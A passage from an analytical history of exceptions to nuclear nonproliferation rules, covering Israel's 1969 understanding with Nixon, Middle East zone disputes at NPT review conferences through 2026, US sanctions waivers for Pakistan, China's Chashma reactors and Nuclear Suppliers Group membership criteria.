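Nixon declined to use the jets as leverage. According to the State Department's documentary history *The Rogers Plan*, he also cancelled a planned high-level meeting on the subject after approving guidance for a talk with Rabin. At that talk, on 29 July, Packard and the acting secretary of state, Elliot Richardson, asked Rabin whether Israel would sign the NPT, whether "non-introduction" meant not possessing weapons, and whether Israel would hold back its Jericho missiles for three years. They had nothing to threaten him with if he refused. Rabin gave no answers and later suggested leaving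 the matter for Meir's visit.

### What is documented and what is inferred

The papers from after the meeting, many of them reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), are fairly clear about its results. On 7 October Kissinger passed on Rabin's replies that Israel would not become a nuclear power, would consider the NPT after its election, and would not deploy strategic missiles until at least 1972. When Kissinger asked how a country could become a nuclear power without possessing nuclear weapons, Rabin said only that Israel preferred its own wording.

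Kissinger also recorded that Nixon had told Meir his main concern was that Israel should "make no visible introduction of nuclear weapons or undertake a nuclear test program". This was close to Rabin's 1968 definition. In November Kissinger advised that Israel's assurances gave the administration, on its internal record, a "rationale for standing down". On 23 February 1970, Rabin told him that in light of Nixon's conversation with Meir, Israel had "no intention to sign the NPT". The White House ended the visits to Dimona without telling lower-level officials, one of whom was still trying to arrange another visit that June.

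What Meir said to Nixon is unknown. Cohen and Burr think she probably admitted that Israel had the capability and may have assured him that it was a last resort, but they call this reconstruction "informed speculation". Nixon later said he had dictated a record, but when an aide asked for it in December 1969, Kissinger wrote "have never seen" on the request. The Washington Times (2009) noted that no single piece of paper describes the accord. The idea that Israel stayed silent in exchange for Washington no longer pressing is also an inference, but a strong one, because Rabin cited the conversation to justify Israel's refusal and both governments then behaved as if they had such a deal.

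One document complicates the usual account that Nixon promised in September to drop the subject of the NPT. On 8 October, twelve days after the meeting, Kissinger recommended telling Rabin that the president wanted Meir to make "a vigorous personal effort" to win her cabinet's approval of the treaty, and Nixon agreed. So either Nixon had not made that promise, or he wanted the request on file although he did not expect Israel to meet it.

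Israel's treatment was also less exceptional in 1969 than it later became. That February, Nixon ordered his administration not to press other governments to ratify the treaty, and Kissinger had told two aides that states with serious security problems would try to get the bomb and that the United States should not interfere. The United States changed its approach after India's 1974 test but kept its understanding with Israel, so what had been close to general policy became special treatment.

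### Tolerance compared with a waiver

Cohen and Burr describe the arrangement as "don't ask, don't tell". Israeli governments of the left and right have kept to it, and Israel made no public display of its nuclear capability even at the worst moments of the 1973 war. The US government has kept to it in dealings with Congress. When a congressman asked the State Department in 1975 what it knew about the Israeli programme, the department refused, even in a classified hearing, to endorse the CIA's estimate that Israel had already produced weapons. Its officials worried that if such a statement leaked it "would have the effect of fact".

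A waiver gives other governments terms they can invoke. India's lists the commitments on which it rests, confines trade to inspected facilities and lets any member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group call for a meeting. Israel gave its 1969 undertakings only to the United States. If Israel tested a nuclear weapon, Egypt could cite Israel's signature of the test-ban treaty, but not its promises to Nixon. Israel also cannot cite the 1969 understanding to claim a right.

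The two forms also differ in how they could end. The suppliers could repeal India's waiver only by consensus, while an American president could abandon the 1969 understanding alone. The president would still face Kissinger's problem of explaining the change in public.

The understanding spared Israel pressure over its weapons, but it never gave Israel a general right to nuclear trade or entitled it to buy a power reactor. The suppliers' 1992 rule applied to Israel in full, because IAEA inspectors can visit its research reactor at Soreq but not the one at Dimona.

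### The attempt to gain nuclear trade

Israel tried to change this while the Indian deal was under negotiation. In March 2007 it gave the Nuclear Suppliers Group a dozen criteria for deciding which states outside the NPT could receive nuclear exports. The documents became public that September. A wire report in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, described the effort as quiet lobbying and predicted that it would worry Arab governments.

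Israel had a practical reason to ask. According to the Arms Control Association's *Israel, Neighbors Mull Nuclear Power Programs*, Israeli officials confirmed in August 2007 that they were studying a 1,200 to 1,500 megawatt reactor at Shivta, in the Negev. It would have been Israel's first power reactor and could have met up to a tenth of the country's electricity demand. The officials said they would accept IAEA inspection of any new reactor.

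Israel's proposed criteria required states to have complied fully with any earlier nuclear cooperation agreement, which India would have had trouble showing after its 1974 explosion. They did not require states to ratify the test-ban treaty or stop producing bomb material. The Arms Control Association's *Israel's Nuclear Trade Proposal in the Context of the U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal* (2007) noted these omissions and took the proposal as evidence that making an exception for one state leads others to request exceptions.

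The request failed. Nicholas Burns, who led the American negotiations with India, had already said in July that Washington would not suggest a similar deal "with any other country in the world". The Media Line, a news agency covering the Middle East, reported that the United States had refused Israel the treatment it was giving India. The suppliers never adopted the criteria, and in September 2008 they exempted only India from their rule. *Why India and Not Israel?* (2008), a commentary from Watching America that month, complained that no supplier had a principled reason for treating the two countries differently. It pointed out that Israel had at least signed the test-ban treaty, which India had not.

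Hopes rose again in July 2010, when the Israeli finance minister, Yuval Steinitz, described an American "declaration of willingness" to cooperate on civil nuclear energy as a breakthrough. But the Arms Control Association's *Prospect of Nuclear Deal With Israel Dismissed* noted that Israel remained ineligible for major nuclear trade under both American law and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines.

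Israel's opacity may itself have been an obstacle. India had declared its weapons, so it could offer to divide its reactors into civilian and military groups and open the civilian ones to inspectors. Israel could offer inspections at a new plant, but it could not publish a comparable plan without admitting it had a military programme.

### The promise of a Middle East zone

Egypt ratified the NPT in 1981, and since Oman joined in 1997 Israel has been the only state in the Middle East outside it. Egypt and Iran first proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the region in 1974, and in 1990 Egypt widened the proposal to a zone free of all weapons of mass destruction, including chemical and biological weapons. Israel would have to disarm for such a zone to exist, and its governments have long maintained that regional peace must come first.

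The zone became tied to the NPT's extension in 1995, when the treaty's initial 25-year term was ending and its members met to decide how long to extend it. The United States wanted an indefinite extension. Arab governments were reluctant to make permanent a treaty that Israel had refused to join. To win their support, the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution that called on all states in the region to join the treaty, accept comprehensive safeguards and work towards the zone. The conference adopted it without a vote, alongside the extension. The Arab states had wanted the resolution to name Israel, but it named no state.

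The Arab governments gave up more in this exchange than they received. The extension was permanent and took effect by the conference's own decision, whereas the resolution had no deadline and depended on a state that had not joined the treaty. The Arab governments have since used the treaty's review conferences, which usually meet every five years and reach their conclusions by consensus, to demand what they were promised.

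| Conference | Outcome | Middle East issue |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Indefinite extension, but no agreed review of the treaty's operation | Resolution on joining the treaty and creating a zone |
| 2000 | Agreed final document | Document names Israel in calling for it to join |
| 2005 | No agreed conclusions | One of several disputes, along with Iran's programme and disarmament |
| 2010 | Agreed plan of action | Plan for a conference on the zone in 2012 |
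| 2015 | No agreed document | Dispute over convening the zone conference |
| 2022 | No agreed document | Not the cause; the conference failed over Ukraine |
| 2026 | No agreed document | Dispute over Iran, and over American and Israeli attacks on its facilities |

NPT members came closest to acting on the promise in 2010, when they asked the UN secretary-general and the resolution's three sponsors to convene a conference in 2012 for all the states of the Middle East. The United States joined the consensus and then criticised the document for singling out Israel. The Associated Press (2010) reported in September that the head of the IAEA, Yukiya Amano, had also pressed Israel during a visit, inviting it to consider joining the NPT and asking it to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection.

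The 2012 conference never met. The United States announced in November that the conditions were not right, and Egypt protested the following spring by walking out of a preparatory meeting for the next review. Israeli and Arab diplomats held several rounds of talks in Switzerland in 2013 and 2014, but they couldn't agree on an agenda because Israel wanted to discuss regional security in general and the Arab side wanted to discuss the zone.

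At the 2015 review conference, Egypt and other Arab states pressed for a firm date for a meeting on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. They wanted the UN secretary-general to convene it whether or not Israel had accepted its terms. The United States, backed by Britain and Canada, rejected the plan, so the conference adopted no final document. The Arab states then turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, and it set up an annual conference on the zone. Israel and the United States did not attend the first session in November 2019.

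The 2022 failure had a different cause. Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

Israel came back into the dispute in May 2026, this time because of its use of force. Iran and several other governments argued that two nuclear-armed states, the United States and Israel, had attacked the safeguarded facilities of a non-nuclear-weapon state. An earlier draft of the conference's final document had condemned the attacks. The last draft dropped the condemnation but kept a sentence declaring that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to diplomats cited in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the American delegation insisted on keeping the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected to the missing condemnation.

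The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the draft forward for adoption. He said there were difficulties with more than one section but called the sentence on Iran "a very important reason" for the impasse. In an interview with the newspaper Kommersant, the head of the Russian delegation, Andrei Belousov, instead blamed Israeli and American actions (Chernenko 2026, *Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия*).

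In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, though they cannot ignore them. His advice makes sense for Ukraine, which had no part in the treaty's bargain. It is harder to apply to the Middle East, because a promise about the region helped secure the treaty's indefinite extension.

### Whether silence limits the damage

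Later events give some support to Kissinger's argument for silence. No supplier or treaty body has ever ruled that Israel may keep its weapons outside the NPT, so nobody can cite such a ruling as a precedent. Israel itself had no earlier ruling to cite when it sought nuclear trade in 2007. Arab states joined the treaty and stayed in it during decades when most of their governments believed that Israel had the bomb. Their membership doesn't prove that silence helped, since they had other reasons to join, including their relations with Washington. But an announced arsenal would have put their governments under more pressure at home to respond.

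Egypt and other Arab governments argue that silence makes the exception worse because nobody asks Israel for anything in return. That is slightly too strong, since Washington did ask Israel not to test or declare its weapons, and the absence of an Israeli test has some value for the region. Still, the treaty's members got no inspections, no limit on the arsenal and no commitment they could hold Israel to under the understanding. India's concessions were modest, but they included inspections at eight more reactors and public promises on exports.

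The 1969 papers lend the Arab complaint some support, because they show that American officials had considered asking Israel for more. In June, Packard suggested that the United States could accept a secret Israeli research programme if Israel signed the NPT and gave assurances that it would not deploy weapons. Joseph Sisco, the State Department official responsible for the region, thought that using arms deliveries as leverage would be "futile and probably counterproductive". Nixon ruled out that leverage, so neither view was tested.

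Cohen and Burr argue that governments cannot properly discuss a nuclear-free Middle East, or a new status for Israel within the nuclear rules, while Israel's nuclear position goes unacknowledged, and that this silence exposes the United States to charges of double standards. The United States and Israel usually reply, as Ynetnews reported, that Iran, a member of the NPT, is the region's most urgent proliferation threat. That may be right, but it does not answer the Arab complaint about what treaty members get for keeping their promises.

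Kissinger's case has also weakened with time. He wanted to keep the Israeli bomb secret from the public, which learned of it long ago. Nixon said on American television in 1992 that he knew Israel had it. The official silence remains, and it spares governments from having to act on what they know. It also leaves Arab governments without a decision to challenge, so they keep returning to the 1995 resolution, the one text in which the treaty's members promised them something.

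## Pakistan and sanctions set aside

Congress wrote sanctions for states that worked towards a bomb outside the rules. Presidents found that Pakistan had incurred these sanctions, and Congress then gave those presidents ways to set them aside. The laws remained in place. *Assistance to Pakistan* (2011), a section of the US Code, forbids military aid unless the president certifies that Pakistan has no nuclear explosive device, although Pakistan announced six nuclear tests in 1998.

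Four laws matter here, each known by its sponsor's name. Hathaway's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000) summarises three of them. The fourth, the Solarz amendment, appears in the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013).

| Law | What triggers the cut-off of aid | How a president could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Symington (1976) | Dealing in enrichment equipment outside international safeguards | A waiver for Pakistan, added in 1981 |
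| Glenn (1977) | A nuclear explosion by a non-nuclear-weapon state | No lasting way until Congress passed waiver laws in 1998 and 1999 |
| Pressler (1985) | The lack of a yearly certificate that Pakistan has no device | Signing the certificate; from 1999, a waiver |
| Solarz (1985) | Illegal attempts to buy American goods for a bomb | A waiver for "common defense and security" |

### Aid during the Afghan war

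According to *Nuclear Sanctions* (Grimmett 2001), the Carter administration suspended aid to Pakistan in April 1979 after obtaining what it considered incontrovertible evidence that the country was secretly building an enrichment plant. The plant was at Kahuta, near Islamabad. Eight months later Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main route for American help to the Afghan resistance.

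Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, advised him that winning Pakistan's support would take more arms aid and "a decision that our security policy cannot be dictated by our nonproliferation policy" (Foreign Policy, *The F-16 Fiasco*, 2011). By January 1980, American officials were looking for what the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* calls a "workaround" to the Symington amendment.

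In a clause enacted on 29 December 1981, Congress let President Reagan waive the Symington amendment for Pakistan until 30 September 1987 if he judged aid to be in the national interest. Carter had offered $400 million over two years. Reagan agreed to $3.2 billion over six years and the sale of 40 F-16 fighters, according to a press report, *Pakistan Balking at Jet Purchase*, which adds that Saudi Arabia would pay cash for the first six. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that about 40 per cent of American assistance in the 1980s came as military purchase credits that Pakistan did not have to repay.

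The aid was supposed to stop if Pakistan tested a weapon. The waiver was also supposed to expire, but the US Code records six extensions between 1987 and 1993. In 1994 Congress dropped the expiry date for violations that predated that year's nonproliferation law.

### Red lines and certificates

Reagan did object to the weapons programme. According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, in July 1982 he secretly sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Pakistan's military ruler, General Zia-ul-Haq, with American intelligence about it. Reagan himself warned Zia that year that aid would end if Pakistan took certain steps, such as assembling or testing a nuclear device.

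In 1984 American officials added a five per cent limit on enrichment. Uranium at that level can fuel a reactor but not a bomb, and Zia had told the American ambassador that Pakistan would stay below it. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr 2015) traces the argument in Washington over what to threaten if Pakistan exceeded the limit. Kenneth Adelman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted Reagan to say outright that aid would stop. In his letter of 12 September, Reagan said only that higher enrichment would have "the same implications" as the other forbidden steps. Zia replied in November without mentioning the limit.

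Within two years Adelman's agency concluded that Pakistan had broken the pledge and made enough highly enriched uranium for at least one device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2016). In August 1987 Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, told Zia that American intelligence showed enrichment above 90 per cent. Zia laughed off the charge and said the Americans "will have to accept my word".

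Presidents nevertheless signed the Pressler certificate five times, from November 1985 to October 1989. Whether the certificates were false depends on what "possess" means. According to a 1991 intelligence estimate, Pakistan had a workable design and components that it could assemble at short notice. If nobody had assembled them, a lawyer could argue that Pakistan possessed no device. Israel had relied on a similar reading of "introduce". Senator John Glenn made the comparison with Israel in 1984, when he told Pakistani officials that they were developing weapons while "stopping short of testing".

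The president also had to certify that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of Pakistan possessing a device, a claim that was harder to defend. Reagan told Congress in December 1987 that aid was the most effective way to dissuade Pakistan, but over the previous three years Pakistan had taken the aid and exceeded the enrichment limit.

In July 1987 American customs agents arrested Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani national who was trying to buy a special steel for enrichment centrifuges and beryllium for weapons. Adelman wanted Reagan to invoke the Solarz amendment. The State Department replied that this could weaken the president's negotiating position with Moscow at a critical stage of the talks on Afghanistan. A jury convicted Pervez on 17 December, the same day Reagan certified to Congress that Pakistan had no nuclear device. On 15 January 1988 Reagan invoked the Solarz penalty and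 waived it. The decision released $480 million, the first part of a six-year aid package worth $4.2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Agrees to Continued Aid to Pakistan*.

James Leach, a Republican congressman, had argued at a hearing the previous July that the Solarz amendment put the administration so much on the spot that "a national security waiver is virtually inevitable". He suggested a partial cut instead. Norman Wulf, who was running Adelman's agency by December, proposed in a memorandum that the administration hold back certain weapons, such as radar aircraft, until Pakistan reduced its enrichment. A reader wrote "NO" beside that paragraph. The administration did not want to impose even a smaller penalty, though one would have been easier to use.

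### The cut-off, the tests and September 2001

Soviet forces finished leaving Afghanistan in February 1989. In March 1990 President George H. W. Bush still waived the Symington amendment for another year, but in October he could not make the Pressler certification, and most economic and military aid stopped. Wulf had warned in 1987 that the relationship would be hard to sustain after the Afghan war unless Pakistan showed some nuclear restraint.

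The end of the war seems to explain the timing of the cut-off better than any change in Pakistan's capability does, because Pakistani officials date their ability to explode a device to 1984 or 1985. Bush may still have had more damning intelligence than Reagan did. The cut-off kept Pakistan from receiving military equipment it had already bought, and its contracts required it to pay the United States for storage. In February 1996, through the Brown amendment, Congress let the president forgive the storage costs and limited the Pressler ban to military aid.

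India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. President Clinton imposed the Glenn sanctions on both countries, the first time any president had used them. They ended most aid, arms sales and government credit, barred American banks from most lending to the two governments, and required the United States to oppose loans from international institutions. The law contained no procedure for lifting the sanctions.

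Congress began to loosen the sanctions less than seven weeks after Pakistan's last test. *India and Pakistan* (Rennack 2003) explains that American wheat farmers wanted to take part in auctions where Pakistan was a large buyer, so a law of 14 July 1998 exempted farm credits. That October, Congress allowed one-year waivers of most economic sanctions, and in October 1999 it gave the president permanent authority to waive all the sanctions, including the military restrictions. Hathaway's article for the Arms Control Association describes how lawmakers who had applauded strict sanctions were, within 18 months, urging the president to waive them.

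So the sanctions were already weak when al-Qaeda attacked the United States on 11 September 2001. Clinton had used his new authority more generously for India than for Pakistan, where General Pervez Musharraf had just overthrown the elected government. Eleven days after the attacks, President George W. Bush removed all the remaining test-related sanctions on both countries. The move was urgent because Pakistan borders Afghanistan, and Washington included India to treat the two countries equally.

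Two other American laws still blocked most aid to Pakistan, one because of the coup and the other because of unpaid debts. On 24 September the United States rescheduled $379 million of debt, enough to clear the arrears. Bush then used a special power to send $100 million in two payments, as part of a $600 million package. In October Congress let him set the coup law aside as well.

Pakistan's record offers little evidence that either aid or sanctions can stop a country from building the bomb. Pakistan produced its first highly enriched uranium while it was receiving aid, and it tested weapons and started a plutonium reactor after eight years without military aid. Aid may have helped restrain testing, since Pakistan held no tests in the 1980s, but India's tests are the obvious reason Pakistan tested in 1998. A 2013 State Department report, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, judged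 that decades of international pressure had had little direct impact on India's or Pakistan's attitude to nuclear weapons.

Unlike India's waiver, Pakistan's exception was easy to withdraw, and the elder Bush did so in 1990 by declining to sign a certificate.

### The Khan network and the refused deal

Abdul Qadeer Khan helped set up the network that bought equipment abroad for Kahuta. He had also been selling centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and these sales became public in early 2004. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February, and Musharraf pardoned him the next day. The United States, which wanted Musharraf's help against al-Qaeda, imposed no penalty on his government for the sales. In June it designated Pakistan a major non-NATO ally, a status that makes it easier to buy American arms.

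American officials had known about the purchasing side of this network for years. After the Pervez trial, the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the network "could not exist without the umbrella of government approval, protection, and funding". Reagan waived the Solarz penalty about two weeks later. Khan did much of his selling in the 1990s, when the Pressler sanctions were in force, which weakens the case that the waiver made his exports possible.

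In a 2007 law on American strategy towards Pakistan, Congress declared that for a country to maintain a supply network for illicit nuclear technology "would be inconsistent with that country being considered an ally". The same law called Pakistan "a critical ally". Its conditions on military aid for 2008 all concerned al-Qaeda, the Taliban and similar groups, not nuclear exports. Pakistan had by then tightened its export laws and its supervision of nuclear staff, and American officials gave it credit for doing so.

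Khan's record mattered more when Pakistan sought the same treatment as India. Warburg (2012), in *Nonproliferation Policy Crossroads*, records that Pakistan asked Washington for similar exceptions. Sargana (2023), in *Strategic Considerations Overriding the Non-Proliferation Priorities*, gives a Pakistani academic's view that the waiver for India was discriminatory and that Pakistan's intense lobbying against it achieved nothing. Bush answered Pakistan's request in Islamabad in March 2006, saying that India and Pakistan had different needs and different histories. Commentators generally took "histories" as a reference to Khan.

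This was a serious reason to refuse. Pakistan's most celebrated nuclear official had sold weapons technology to other countries, which India had not done. But those sales cannot be the whole explanation, because Washington also refused Israel, which had no comparable export scandal. Warburg's account of American motives suggests another reason. Bush and his secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, wanted India as a democratic counterweight to China, and Pakistan, as China's ally, could not serve that purpose. They wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, but they could get that in exchange for money and aircraft.

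Warburg counts Rice's promise of advanced fighters to Pakistan among the origins of the nuclear offer to India, because American diplomats then needed something to give the anxious Indian government. On this account, favourable treatment of Pakistan, itself a holdout, helped produce a larger exception for India.

### The Chinese reactors

Pakistan already had another supplier in China. According to American government reports, Chinese nuclear material and expertise reached Pakistan over many years, and China may also have provided weapons design information. China had sold Pakistan two power reactors at Chashma, in Punjab, before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. Kan recounts in *China's Nuclear Technology Sales To Pakistan* that the Bush administration supported China's entry despite concern in Congress that China did not require comprehensive safeguards from its customers.

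Hibbs (2017) reports in *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* that when China joined the group, it said it would keep supplying fuel to the two existing reactors and disclosed no plans to export more reactors. In 2010 China announced that it would supply Pakistan with two more, Chashma-3 and Chashma-4.

To get around the 1992 rule, China invoked the rule's exception for existing agreements. It claimed that an earlier nuclear trade pact with Pakistan covered the new reactors, an argument diplomats call "grandfathering". The United States formally contested the claim from 2010, and China never supported it by showing the other members an earlier commercial contract for the two reactors.

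Russia had already used the same argument. In the 1990s it claimed that a 1988 agreement with India allowed it to sell reactors there. The United States objected and asked to see a commercial contract, Russia did not provide one, and the sale went ahead. The other suppliers had no means of stopping either sale. The IAEA inspects the Chashma reactors, so China could also say that, on the narrow reading of Article III, it was meeting its treaty obligations.

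By 2017, according to Hibbs, the group as a whole was no longer actively pursuing the matter. China had meanwhile started building reactors in Karachi too, where two larger units began operating in 2021 and 2022. Construction of a fifth reactor at Chashma started at the end of 2024.

Hibbs reports that China's formal defence relied on the earlier pact, not on India's waiver. The waiver would have been a poor legal argument because it names only India, and citing it would have implied that Pakistan needed one too. But the waiver did matter politically. While the group was considering India's case, China called for a decision based on "non-discrimination", which many members understood as a request to give Pakistan equal consideration. Pakistan sought parity from the start and later applied to join the group.

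### Whether the India waiver caused the sales

The timing supports those who blame the waiver. In 2006 Pakistani officials said that China intended to export more reactors but would not announce them until the United States and India had approved their own agreement. The announcement did come after that approval.

The suppliers had also become less willing to object. In 2001 Russia sent fuel to India's Tarapur reactors, relying on the exception for the safe operation of existing plants. Virtually every other member thought this broke the guidelines, and in 2004 Russia suspended the supply. It invoked the same exception in 2006 and met little opposition. Hibbs connects this change to the American proposal for India, which the group had not yet approved. Holding Russia to the rule was awkward while the United States, the rule's main defender, was asking for a much larger exception.

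However, China had been helping Pakistan's nuclear programme long before anyone proposed a waiver for India, and it had lasting strategic reasons to continue. It also did not need the waiver to make its claim, because Russia had already shown that a supplier could assert an old agreement, decline to produce a contract and deliver the reactors.

The officials' remark in 2006 does not settle whether China had already planned the sale or decided on it in response to the India deal, because Bush had promised India nuclear trade the year before. China's own statements do not settle it either. If the earlier pact really covered Chashma-3 and Chashma-4, then China had agreed to supply them before it joined the group and did not tell the other members. In that case the India waiver did not cause the sale. If China's disclosure in 2004 was complete, the grandfathering claim was false and the decision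 came later, perhaps because of India. The missing contract makes the grandfathering claim doubtful, but China could have had plans in 2004 without a contract and not disclosed them.

The waiver probably influenced the timing of China's announcement and the other suppliers' weak response more than it influenced China's decision to sell the reactors. If the group had refused India, the United States could have opposed the Chashma sale without having just obtained an exception of its own, and it could have cited Russia's suspension of fuel in 2004 as proof that objections worked. That might have delayed the reactors or made the sale diplomatically harder for China, but Russia's earlier reactor sale to India suggests that China would still have gone ahead.

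## Naming a country or setting criteria

An exception can name the state it benefits, or it can set criteria and cover any state that meets them. India's waiver applies only to India. The Bush administration at first considered asking the Nuclear Suppliers Group to lift its rule for India on the basis of specific criteria. But according to Hibbs, the United States, France and Russia, which all wanted to sell India nuclear equipment, insisted on an exception for India alone.

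The Nuclear Suppliers Group faced the choice between naming a country and setting criteria twice more after 2008, first when it tightened its rule on its most sensitive exports and then when India applied to join.

### The 2011 rule on enrichment and reprocessing

After Khan's sales of enrichment technology came to light, President Bush urged the group to ban exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that did not already have it. Virtually every other member objected, according to *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (Hibbs 2011), and in 2008 the United States accepted a list of criteria instead. Members took almost three more years to agree on the list. Turkey, for example, objected to criteria it considered subjective, such as whether a buyer had a "credible and coherent rationale" for wanting the technology. South Africa was the last government to consent,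 at the group's annual meeting in Noordwijk, the Netherlands, in June 2011.

The new rule is in paragraph 6 of the guidelines, which had previously asked suppliers only to exercise restraint. In the text still in force in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), suppliers should not authorise these exports unless the buyer meets at least six criteria:

- It is a party to the NPT and complies fully with it.
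- The IAEA is not pursuing it over a serious breach of safeguards.
- It follows the group's guidelines and has reported to the UN Security Council that it has effective export controls.
- It has an agreement with the supplier that covers non-explosive use, permanent safeguards and resale.
- It has promised the supplier to protect the material and plant physically to an agreed standard.
- It has committed itself to IAEA safety standards and adheres to the accepted safety conventions.

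The buyer must also have comprehensive safeguards and an Additional Protocol. Until then, suppliers may accept other suitable safeguards, including "a regional accounting and control arrangement" approved by the IAEA's board. Argentina and Brazil had not signed an Additional Protocol, but they have a joint agency that inspects both countries' facilities. Horner, in *NSG Revises Rules on Sensitive Exports*, calls the clause a clear reference to that agency. Hibbs could find only one other such arrangement, the European Union's. The clause is therefore close to a named exception for Argentina and Brazil, although it mentions neither.

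The first criterion rules out India, Israel and Pakistan. An American official told Horner that members had agreed on it by the end of 2004, before Bush and Singh announced their deal, so it was not originally meant to take something back from India. By 2011, though, the members knew it would exclude India, and many refused Indian requests to remove or qualify it.

### India's protest and the suppliers' replies

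Indian officials saw the rule as a breach of the 2008 bargain. Anil Kakodkar, former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, called it a "betrayal" (quoted in *New NSG guidelines limit India's access to sensitive nuclear technology*, an article from the anti-nuclear network WISE). S. M. Krishna, the external affairs minister, told parliament in August that the suppliers had granted the exemption "knowing full well" that India had not signed the NPT (domain-b's *India expects NSG members to abide by 2008 clean waiver* (2011)). Foreign secretary Nirupama Rao hinted to television interviewers that India had "leverages" over unwilling suppliers. The news agency IPS took this as a warning, since French, Russian and American companies were negotiating reactor contracts in India.

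The three governments replied warmly but did not promise to sell India the technology. The State Department said the new rule did not detract from its commitment to "full civil nuclear cooperation". Russia made a similar statement. France's ambassador said on 1 July that the rule was "not a measure targeting any particular State" (Ramachandran 2011, *After US and Russia, France reassures India on clean NSG waiver*). A few days later he went further, saying that no existing or future guideline should be read as detracting from India's exemption, according to the Indian newspaper The Hindu. Yet French officials had already made clear that their industry would not transfer this technology to India, and in 2005 American officials had told the Senate that their government would not do so either.

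The suppliers had the better case on the legal point. The waiver had left sensitive exports subject to paragraphs 6 and 7 of the guidelines. India could reply that those paragraphs contained no NPT condition in 2008 and that the group changed the terms afterwards. But Hibbs reports that the suppliers told India when the waiver was granted that they intended to tighten them.

India lost status but little of practical value. It already had its own enrichment and reprocessing technology, and Kakodkar himself did not expect the domestic programme to suffer. But the opposition BJP complained that the new rule put India "on par with countries like Pakistan, North Korea and Israel". The general criterion again grouped India with the other holdouts, from which the waiver had set it apart. Suppliers could also defend a general rule more easily, because they could uphold the NPT and tell India that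 they had not singled it out. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on New Rules on Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (2011) praised the "agreed criteria" without mentioning India.

### India and Pakistan apply to join

Visiting New Delhi in November 2010, President Obama announced that the United States supported India's membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and three other export-control groups. India could already buy reactors and fuel under its waiver, but membership would also give it a veto. Ji (2017) argues in *A path to NSG* that India wanted this power. Hibbs adds that membership would be the "next-best validation" of India's nuclear arsenal, after recognition under the NPT. Membership would not have reopened the dispute over enrichment technology in India's favour, because India would have had to write the group's guidelines into its own law, including the NPT condition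 that excluded it.

When the Nuclear Suppliers Group decides whether to admit a government, it considers, among other factors, whether that government belongs to and complies with the NPT or a treaty creating a nuclear-weapon-free zone. In May 2011 the United States circulated a confidential paper suggesting two ways to admit India, which is outside the NPT. The group could revise the factors "in a manner that would accurately describe India's situation", or it could recognise that they were not mandatory. The first option would have written an exception for India in the form of general criteria. Some delegates at the group's meeting in Noordwijk were very concerned about admitting a state outside the NPT, and the group took no decision.

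India and Pakistan had both formally applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group by the time it met in Seoul in June 2016. The Obama administration, which wanted India admitted before it left office, argued that membership would give India a greater stake in nonproliferation. A Carnegie Endowment commentary advised the group to delay approval because it had not established what the consequences would be. According to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Suppliers Discuss Membership* (2016), the group accepted neither applicant.

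China was the most important of several opponents. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had criticised special treatment for India for more than a decade, and *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, a column in Pakistan's The News International, lists Switzerland among the objectors in 2016. Hibbs thinks the United States may have worn down nearly all of this resistance by the end of that year, while China's position hardened.

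In November 2016 the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *NSG Launches Two-Step Intergovernmental Process* (2016) called for the group to agree first on a formula that was "non-discriminatory and applicable to all non-NPT states", and only then to consider individual applications. That sounds like a formula Pakistan could meet too, but Chinese officials had also begun to say publicly that India must join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, a condition that would disqualify Pakistan as well. Many members concluded that China was not seriously trying to get Pakistan in.

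China had other reasons to keep India out. It had earlier linked India's entry to its own admission to the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the United States opposed. Some participants also thought China wanted to deny India a credential in its campaign for a permanent seat on the Security Council. A government that wants to block an applicant can ask for general criteria and then reject every version proposed.

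### The Grossi draft

Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat and former chair of the group, made the most serious attempt at such criteria. He led the consultations after Seoul, and on 6 December 2016 he circulated a draft of nine commitments that an applicant from outside the NPT would make. The Arms Control Association published the list in *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation*. The table covers whether Pakistan and Israel could have made each commitment, although Israel was not then an applicant.

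| Draft commitment | Pakistan | Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly separate civilian nuclear facilities from non-civilian ones | Yes, with a plan like India's | Only by admitting that it has non-civilian ones |
| Declare all present and future civilian facilities to the IAEA | Yes | Difficult: leaving Dimona off the list would reveal its purpose |
| Have a safeguards agreement covering those facilities | Yes; the IAEA already inspects the Chashma reactors | Yes, for whatever it declared |
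| Have an Additional Protocol covering them | Yes, if it negotiated one | Yes, if it negotiated one |
| Keep imported items out of uninspected facilities | Yes, as a promise | Yes, as a promise |
| Conduct no nuclear test | Yes; it has a moratorium | Yes; it has signed the test-ban treaty |
| Describe its plans and policies in support of the test-ban treaty | Yes; the draft does not require signature | Yes |
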